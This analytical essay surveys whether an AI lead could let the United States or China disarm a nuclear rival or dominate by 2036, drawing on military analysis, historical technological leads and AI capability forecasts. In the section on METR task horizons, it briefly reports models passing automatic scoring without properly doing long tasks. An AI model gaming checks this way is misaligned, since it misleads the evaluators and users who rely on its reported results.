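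Today's underwater drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. The rival would also respond. A fleet that covered the oceans would have to enter waters where the rival could sabotage it, and the rival could also jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that if the oceans ever became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

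Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which they hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Pimpale expects the radar satellites to find these trucks too. A Chinese attacker would not have to hunt for such trucks, because the United States has none. But American submarines can sail straight into the open Atlantic and Pacific, while Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow straits, where the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking them.

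Tracking a rival's nuclear forces well is not enough to disarm it. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100 (0.99 to the power of 100). To raise that to 90%, it needs a 99.9% chance per target. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single miss could be ruinous.

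The attacker also cannot check these percentages, since nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's whole arsenal. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system gave locations for all of China's nuclear weapons with a stated certainty of 100%. To order a strike, the president would have to risk American cities by relying on a system that had never been used for this task.

### Disrupting command and control

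An attacker might instead stop the launch order from reaching the missiles. This could be the quickest route because it may need little more than software and access to the rival's networks. None of these writers gives a timetable for it.

A country with a launch-on-warning system fires back when its sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a rival's system outright. But Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities, and Pimpale thinks an attacker could use such vulnerabilities to confuse the system, slow it down or make its operators doubt it.

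Fearon's first objection is that states already keep much of this equipment off outside networks and could do so more rigorously. They can't isolate all of it, since submarines at sea need some form of radio or acoustic signal, but he expects strong encryption and printed code tables to protect those links. His second objection is that the effect would be temporary, and the rival would still have its weapons once it restored its communications. This seems stronger to me than a claim about encryption that nobody outside government can check. A cyberattack could make a disarming strike easier, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival's communications returned.

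### Missile defence

With good missile defences, an attacker could tolerate a few surviving launchers, but not many. If one submarine fired 200 warheads and the defences stopped 99% of them, two would still get through on average.

Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, similar to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that the American government abandoned because of its cost. The United States is now pursuing missile defence again with its Golden Dome programme. Whether such a system could work against a large arsenal depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the price of one more missile compared with the price of stopping it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the rival can overwhelm the defence by spending a tenth as much. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage.

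That example needs the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs looks hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and overheads make up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Some of it might come from components, which often cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But a company pays for research only once, so research adds little to the price of each interceptor if the company builds tens of thousands. Cheaper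 research would therefore improve the cost-exchange ratio less than one would expect from the companies' accounts.

The rival can also change its weapons to get past missile defences. Fearon mentions decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, and he notes that nuclear weapons don't have to be delivered by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop torpedoes, and if the shield took a decade to build, a rival could use that time to develop them.

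### Would the countermeasures hold?

Fearon also argues that some limits apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice in advance, because it lacks the information. He argues that an AI also can't reliably forecast the outcome of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no test data. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable for any machine. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* discusses an idea close to Aschenbrenner's, in which miniature drones set off small explosions to jam missile launchers. It predicts that such an attack would miss enough launchers to leave potentially dozens of warheads ready to fire.

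The best reply is that countermeasures take time. Fearon acknowledges that there is nearly always a lag between an idea and a working weapon, and that in conventional war it would help if the defender had time to adjust. The same is true of nuclear countermeasures. A defender without advanced AI would have to build new submarines and silos at the old speed and price, while its rival built faster and more cheaply. If the rival stayed ahead for years, the defender might spend more on each new silo than the rival spent on the means to destroy it.

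But the attacker has the harder job, because it has to find nearly every weapon, while the defender needs only a few to survive. Some of the defender's measures are also quick and fairly cheap, such as dispersing its missile trucks, sending more submarines to sea or building decoys. A country leading in AI would need a very large cost advantage to overcome these difficulties.

Another reply is that superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. Winter-Levy accepts this possibility. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon calls this style of argument "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. He says there is no way to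 plan for an AI that can do anything physics allows. He is right that such a claim is useless for choosing a policy, but it could still be true. A forecaster has to leave some probability for methods that nobody can describe, and this literature contains no estimate of how much.

A forecast that ends in 2036 depends a good deal on when superintelligence arrives. A forecaster who expects it in 2028, with automated factories soon afterwards, can give a strategic monopoly a substantial chance without contradiction. To do the same while expecting superintelligence in 2033, they would have to believe that a country could design, build and deploy the satellites, drones and interceptors within three years, and that its rival would do too little to stop it. I find that combination very hard to believe.

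Lesser advantages are more plausible within the decade. Fearon says early users of AI might seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival doesn't consider vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will help defenders more once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

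### How fast armed forces adopt AI

Even these lesser advantages require armed forces to change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four components of a military revolution: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and new organisations. An AI company can supply the technology, and perhaps some of the designs, but the armed forces have to do the rest.

Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AGI before the 2030s. He assumes that major economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely, though he does not derive this from a study of past adoption. On these assumptions, widespread military use would begin in the mid-2030s at the earliest.

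Henry and Shattuck report similar views from an October 2025 conference of specialists in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*. Participants described armed forces as conservative and slow to change, and thought AI was unlikely to negate second-strike capability. They also thought that the United States led in frontier models while China was ahead in using AI across its economy and government. If China's armed forces are also good at putting AI to use, they could turn it into military power sooner, which could offset part of an American lead.

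RAND has studied what the armed forces would have to change. Henry and Shattuck cite its 2025 working paper, *An AI Revolution in Military Affairs?*, on how AI could speed up military decisions. The same lead author followed it with a longer report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026). The four, according to its abstract, are quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence. The report suggests that American forces look for ways to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resilience to cyberattack.

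ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's example of quantity against quality. One side has 300 superb autonomous fighters, each able to destroy nine enemy aircraft for every one lost. The other has 950 cheap drones. The result follows from a rule known as Lanchester's square law, which dates from the First World War:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each aircraft × (number of aircraft)²

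The fighters score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones score 1 × 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The rule squares the number of aircraft because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. It assumes that every aircraft can reach the fight, which cheap drones might not be able to do across the western Pacific.

If the example holds, a lead in AI would help an air force less if it kept buying small numbers of expensive aircraft. To exploit AI fully, the United States would have to change what it buys and have factories that could mass-produce drones.

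The armed forces have moved faster with software. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, in December 2025, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) finds that armed forces worldwide are increasing their investment in AI at a growing rate. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design for software that would draft options for commanders. It cites press coverage of American reliance on Anthropic's model Claude. One of its authors worked on requirements for AI ground weapons at a South Korean defence agency until 2025.

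This is good evidence that armed forces will quickly adopt AI that runs on computers they already own, but much weaker evidence about how soon they could put thousands of interceptors into orbit or fill an ocean with drones.

### Attacks before the advantage exists

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have no reason to wait for that to happen before acting. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, any attack to prevent this would have to come before the system was finished. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might think it had a good chance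 of winning, in which case the American lead would be too small to leave any time for safety.

If China can steal US AI research by spying, it can keep up, and the United States gains little from the race. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

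10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one in nine. The result depends heavily on the 2. Someone who believed that winning the race alone was worth more than 10 would race whatever the rival did. Many advocates of racing probably do believe that, so the disagreement is largely about how good victory would be once the risks of war and loss of control are taken into account.

Governments have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not go ahead. To make mutual sabotage less likely to end in war, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities and communicate clearly how they would escalate.

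Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Participants at Henry and Shattuck's conference generally thought strikes on data centres unlikely and were more worried about cyberattacks and other covert interference. Mueller explains that covert methods are hard to deter because a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attack if it may never learn who was responsible.

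Leaders would act on their expectations, as Mueller stresses. Suppose that in 2029 the Chinese government expects the United States to have superintelligence in 2031 and the ability to disarm China in 2036. Its best chance for sabotage would be before 2031, because a finished system could already be working on the weapons and might help defend itself. The danger of conflict would then peak at least five years before the expected advantage, even if Fearon is right and the advantage never comes. Pimpale expects rivals to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning while the leading country's projects are still under construction.

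Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would make this period safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about who has which capabilities, so a quick and open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed leads companies and governments to cut corners and could convince a state that it must strike first.

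The United States has not decided what to do if China is ahead. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. China's leaders may see less reason to intervene. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, then copy its work and try to put it to better use.

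## Past technological leads as a guide to timing

If China copied American AGI, the American lead would last only as long as the copying took. Nobody can know in advance how long that would be, but historians can work out how long rivals took to copy many earlier technologies. Forecasters who use reference-class reasoning take the times from similar past cases as a first estimate, then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new case.

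Suppose a planner finds five weapons that one great power had before its rival, and the leads lasted one, three, four, six and 15 years. The median is four years, so she starts by expecting a lead in a new weapon to last about that long. Four of the five leads ended within a decade, so she also starts with an 80% chance that this one will. She can do this without guessing at the strength of economic feedback, which RAND's model requires, but she has to choose the right cases, and people who disagree about AI tend to choose different ones.

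### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. American intelligence had expected it to last longer. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
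|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

More analysis made forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb more precise but less accurate. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum of July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman that a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". He gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than 14 months after the memorandum. Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on the test, found that CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate three weeks after it because they were out of touch with the scientists who were detecting it. Hillenkoetter later told Congress that the error was only "a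 few months", but he was counting from the earliest date in the forecast rather than the most probable one.

The analysts had relied on a single precedent, the American bomb project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb. The analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

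But the Soviets had advantages that the Americans had lacked. They knew for certain that a bomb would work, they had captured German scientists, and they had spies in the American project, who according to Burr saved them a year or two. The analysts had evidence that the Soviet programme was large. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to extract uranium metal from ore, while the United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium ore for such a programme. An American lab's schedule would be an equally poor guide to how long a Chinese lab would need to repeat its work.

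It is harder to say how much the monopoly helped the United States. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, when only the United States had atomic weapons. Perhaps Stalin would have gone further without the American bomb. Burr reports that having his own bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which suggests that the monopoly had restrained him a little. But Stalin had other reasons for confidence, since the Communists had just won the civil war in China and most American troops had left Korea. The monopoly may have deterred some Soviet moves, but there is little sign that it let the United States extract concessions.

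American superiority outlasted the monopoly. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953. The Soviet test was also one of the reasons for NSC 68, a U.S. government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending.

The hydrogen bomb appears to have given an even shorter lead. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes CIA historians who put the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, "a scant nine months" after the American one. But that device had a simpler and much less powerful design, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb of the American type until November 1955, three years after the United States. The length of the lead depends on what counts as catching up, as it does with AI. For example, a Chinese model might match an American one on a test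 but cost five times as much to run.

### Dreadnought and the difficulty of copying

HMS Dreadnought, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, was faster than any other battleship. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier ships had a few heavy guns and many lighter ones. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's. Portsmouth dockyard built it quickly, in about 15 months, partly to convince other countries that they could not catch up. Germany began building its first equivalent, SMS Nassau, in July 1907 and had it in service by October 1909, less than three years after Dreadnought.

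Britain was first because it built faster, though Japan and the United States had the same idea. Japan had started a similar ship five months before Dreadnought but couldn't get enough heavy guns for it, and American designers had been working on another since 1904.

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on whether it has enough money to buy or build the technology and whether its armed forces can change their recruitment, training and operations to use it. Germany could meet both requirements for dreadnoughts because it had the shipyards and a navy that already sailed battleships.

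According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the jump in warship quality helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to remake or abandon. An advance in AI might help China in the same way if it made American aircraft carriers or fighters much less useful.

Aircraft carriers took a long time to copy because copying them required both money and reorganisation. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. Japan and the United States worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield and attack on its own. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Most other countries never tried. They bought submarines and anti-ship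 missiles to use against carriers instead, which suggests that a lead may lose its value if rivals can counter it, even if they cannot copy it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied his theory to AI systems built for particular tasks. He expected AI to spread quickly if armed forces could adapt commercial products, since companies in many countries would have a reason to copy one another. He expected it to spread slowly if the important uses came from secret military research, or if only the richest countries could afford the computing power. Software generally spreads faster than hardware. Horowitz pointed out that a Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside as one flown by a remote pilot. A country that already had the drones could upgrade them by obtaining the software, and its rivals might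 not notice.

The leading AI models of 2026 are mostly commercial products, which favours rapid copying, but training one takes enormous computing power. Horowitz noted that running a trained algorithm takes much less, so a country that stole a model could use it without repeating the training.

### Electricity and the Industrial Revolution

In the 19th century, every European country got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Horowitz explains that Prussia gained an advantage because its army was the first to work out how to use them together. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry, shift the balance of power only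 after they have spread for decades. In his view, the country that gains most is the one that spreads them most widely through its economy, even if another country invented them or leads the newest industries.

One of Ding's examples is Japan, which led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did, and American businesses put computers to use more widely. Ding attributes much of such differences to education, because a country needs many ordinary engineers to adapt a new technology to each industry. If he is right, counting top researchers or comparing the best models will be little help in predicting which country AI will make more powerful.

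Electricity shows why diffusion can take so long. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, and did not supply half until about 1920. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that factories at first used electricity as a direct substitute for a central source of mechanical power. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

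The Industrial Revolution took even longer to change the balance of power. According to CNAS (2021), Europe produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and China about a third. By 1900, Europe produced 62% and China 6%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

These cases concern broad economic power, so they are weaker evidence about individual weapons. Someone could agree with Ding about electricity and still expect an AI cyberweapon to matter in 2029. Pruet and colleagues, like Ding, emphasize general-purpose technologies over specific weapons, but Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary they interviewed, thinks armed forces also have trouble absorbing the technology available to them.

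### The White House on a second Great Divergence

Historians call the economic separation of Europe from China and India the Great Divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper published in January, considers whether AI could cause another one. The Council compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and finds the United States first on most measures, with China second and the European Union third. It infers that AI could substantially raise the output of countries that embrace it, but does not forecast how far countries will diverge or by when. The paper ends with the Trump administration's policies for keeping the American lead.

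The Council also collects estimates of how much AI will add to output. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects 0.9% to 1.6% in the United States over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide over the same period, and a study for the Bank for International Settlements gives 20% to 45% for the United States. For comparison, one estimate is that the information technology revolution added about 14% to American output.

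Even the top of that range would not produce a Great Divergence by 2036. If AI made the American economy 45% larger and did nothing for China's, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by 45%, but by only 18% if China's economy gained half as much as America's. The original Great Divergence was also slow. On the CNAS figures, the ratio of European to Chinese manufacturing rose about 14-fold in 110 years, an average of 2.4% a year, or about 27% a decade. AI could be as important as the Industrial Revolution, and spread just as unevenly, without making the balance between the United States and China unrecognisable in ten years.

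The Council leaves out AGI, which it considers a subject for separate study. It mentions a 2001 paper in which the economist Robin Hanson calculated that machines able to do every human task could make the economy grow 45% a year. The 45% in the study for the Bank for International Settlements is a total for ten years, whereas an economy that grew 45% a year would be 41 times as large after a decade. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is therefore of little use for judging the scenarios that worry people who believe in a decisive advantage.

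The surge in American AI investment, which added 1.3% to GDP at an annual rate in the first half of 2025, is a weak reason to doubt the lowest estimates, though the Council treats it as one. Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the data centre ever makes anyone more productive.

In the Council's data, the gap between rich and poor countries is also clearer than the gap between the two great powers. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's AI use in 2024, partly because many people there lack electricity. The best models from seven countries, including the United States and China, were within 11 months of one another.

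### AI adoption in 2026

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did, but how much faster depends on what one counts. The Council of Economic Advisers cites two surveys. In one, 78% of organisations used AI in 2024. In the other, by the Census Bureau, about 10% of American firms used it to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4% two years before. In December 2026 Fortune reported, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, that a quarter of businesses were using AI, according to Census figures. Some of the increase since September 2025 may come from a broader definition of use.

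In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. Worldwide, 16.3% of people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. The United States ranked 24th in usage, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which leads in building models.

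Perhaps a quarter of American businesses use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas electric motors supplied less than a twentieth of factory power seventeen years after Edison's power station opened. This comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because a firm counts as a user if a few employees ask a chatbot to draft letters, while a factory had to buy and install its motors. The European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 and found that only 7% used AI significantly, 33% used it infrequently, and 27% did not use it at all.

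Productivity growth is a better sign that businesses have reorganised around a technology, but it takes years to appear. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear in the American figures. One would expect this whether AI resembled the computer or turned out to be a disappointment.

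### How far to trust the cases

There are very few past technological leads to study, and the well-known ones are not a random sample. Dreadnought is famous because she set off an arms race, so a list of famous innovations will include too many that rivals hurried to copy. With so few cases, adding one can also change the average greatly. The atomic bomb, the two-stage hydrogen bomb and Dreadnought gave leads of about four, three and three years, an average of just over three. Stealth aircraft are an equally reasonable choice. The United States had a stealth attack aircraft in service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter entered service in 2017, a lead of about 34 years. Including stealth raises the average to 11 years but the median only from three years to three and a half. This stability is a good reason to prefer the median, but the median doesn't show that a lead can last for decades,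 which is the possibility that worries planners most.

Horowitz's theory gives some guidance on when to expect a long lead. Stealth is expensive, complicated and useless to civilians, so no commercial industry has spread it. AI models, by contrast, have millions of civilian users. A satellite network for tracking submarines would be much more like stealth, even if AI had designed it.

AI also differs from all these technologies in that it might speed up its own diffusion. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas people had to rewire factories for electricity. Firms in the European Central Bank's survey most often named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle to wider use, followed by incompatible systems. Better AI could help with both. It would help less with slow procurement rules or managers who don't want to reorganise their departments.

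Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 navies would have made a century's progress at the old pace, and the newest American missile submarines would face sensors that nobody had expected while those submarines were in service. If AI sped up everything that much, durations from past cases would be far too long to use as forecasts. A follower with comparable AI would also speed up, though.

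Germany spent more than two years building Nassau, its first dreadnought, while a thief could copy a finished AI model in days or less. A lead in AI models would therefore probably be shorter than Britain's lead with Dreadnought. The Dreadnought case may be a fair guide for drones or interceptors, which a rival would still have to manufacture.

### What each reference class implies for 2036

Suppose the United States reaches an important AI capability at the end of 2030. The table applies each historical duration to that date without adjustment.

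| Reference class | Time taken | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Just under 3 years from the first British ship to the first German one | China catches up in late 2033 |
| Atomic bomb | Just over 4 years from the American test to the Soviet one | China catches up in early 2035 |
| Aircraft carrier | 23 years from the British invention to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor | Armed forces learn to use it to full effect around 2053 |
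| Stealth aircraft | About 34 years from American to Chinese service | China catches up around 2064 |
| Electricity | About 38 years from Edison's power station to half of factory power | Half of industry depends on it by around 2068 |
| Industrial Revolution | 110 years from rough parity to European dominance of manufacturing | The balance of power has changed completely by about 2140 |

If Dreadnought or the atomic bomb is the right guide, a US lead in AI would begin and end within the ten-year window. At the end of 2036, the United States would still be alone only in capabilities it had reached after 2032 or 2033, and it would have had little time to build anything with them. If stealth is the better comparison, the lead would last well beyond 2036.

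If AI follows the pattern of electricity and the Industrial Revolution, its main economic effects will come long after the ten-year window. Part of that delay depends on the starting point chosen. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI would reach the stage electricity had reached in 1920 in about 2060. To get there by the end of 2036, it would have to spread 2.7 times as fast as electricity did. Casual use has spread faster than that, but there is no evidence yet that companies are reorganising themselves at anything like the same rate.

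Forecasters can use Dreadnought and the bomb as evidence about how long a lead lasts, and electricity and the carrier as evidence about conversion time, or how long a country takes to turn a technology into an advantage. If AI follows both patterns, China would catch up within about four years, but the United States would need decades to benefit fully from being first, so a lasting advantage by 2036 would be unlikely. It would be much more likely if AI cut conversion time to two or three years for the leader alone, or if the advantage came from a secret military system, as hard to copy as a stealth aircraft, that the leader had started building by about 2030.

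## Forecasts of how fast AI capability will grow

Dreadnought and the electric motor are evidence about what happens after a technology arrives. To predict when an AI advantage could emerge, a planner also needs to know when the AI will arrive. Forecasters estimate this by extrapolating a measured trend, modelling how much AI speeds up the research that improves AI, or asking experts.

Forecasts differ by decades. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast for the AI Futures Project that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in spring 2026 gave dates around 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every desk job.

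### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish them in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone.

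When METR revised its estimates in January 2026, it found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. People usually round these figures to seven months and four months.

The latest value is harder to measure because the tests have become too easy. METR's data file listed Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. As of October, the file had no figures for several newer models.

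Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach year-long tasks is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) = 7.4

which takes 30 months if each doubling takes four months, and 52 months if each takes seven.

| Task length for a person | Doublings from 12 hours | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
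| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | August 2029 | May 2032 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date for year-long tasks by 22 months. That difference matters a lot to someone planning for 2028, but both dates fall well within ten years. The doubling time would have to lengthen to nearly 18 months to push year-long tasks past the end of 2036. A ten-year forecast depends more on whether the trend continues at all and whether an AI that passes year-long tests could also do a year of someone's actual job.

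A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. Metavert reports that the trend at 80% success runs roughly parallel to the trend at 50%, so requiring 80% success delays every date by a fixed number of doublings. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the delay is about nine months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range in about 2023 and 2024, so the four-month doubling time may slightly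 overstate how fast horizons will grow over the next few years.

Some of the measured successes aren't real. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed, because the model had satisfied the scoring without properly doing the task.

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on time horizons, but in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described "huge weaknesses" in that method (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder keeps doubling. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

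### Test tasks and real work

A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Training a model this way to choose a research direction is much harder, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on checkable work but did poorly on tests of judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of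 an AI researcher's job, so the failure there bears directly on when AI could replace one. However, these tests covered public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the METR trend with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about AI use inside their own companies. He finds that models doing this work, which is messier than a benchmark, manage much shorter tasks than the trend implies. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. Four months is a short period to judge from, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic. But if he is right, the dates in the table apply only to tests, and AI will reach the same level of performance in offices and laboratories later.

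### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at about the same strength. If AI is taking over AI research, progress should start to exceed the old trend.

Faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People may have invented that technique without any help from AI.

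METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

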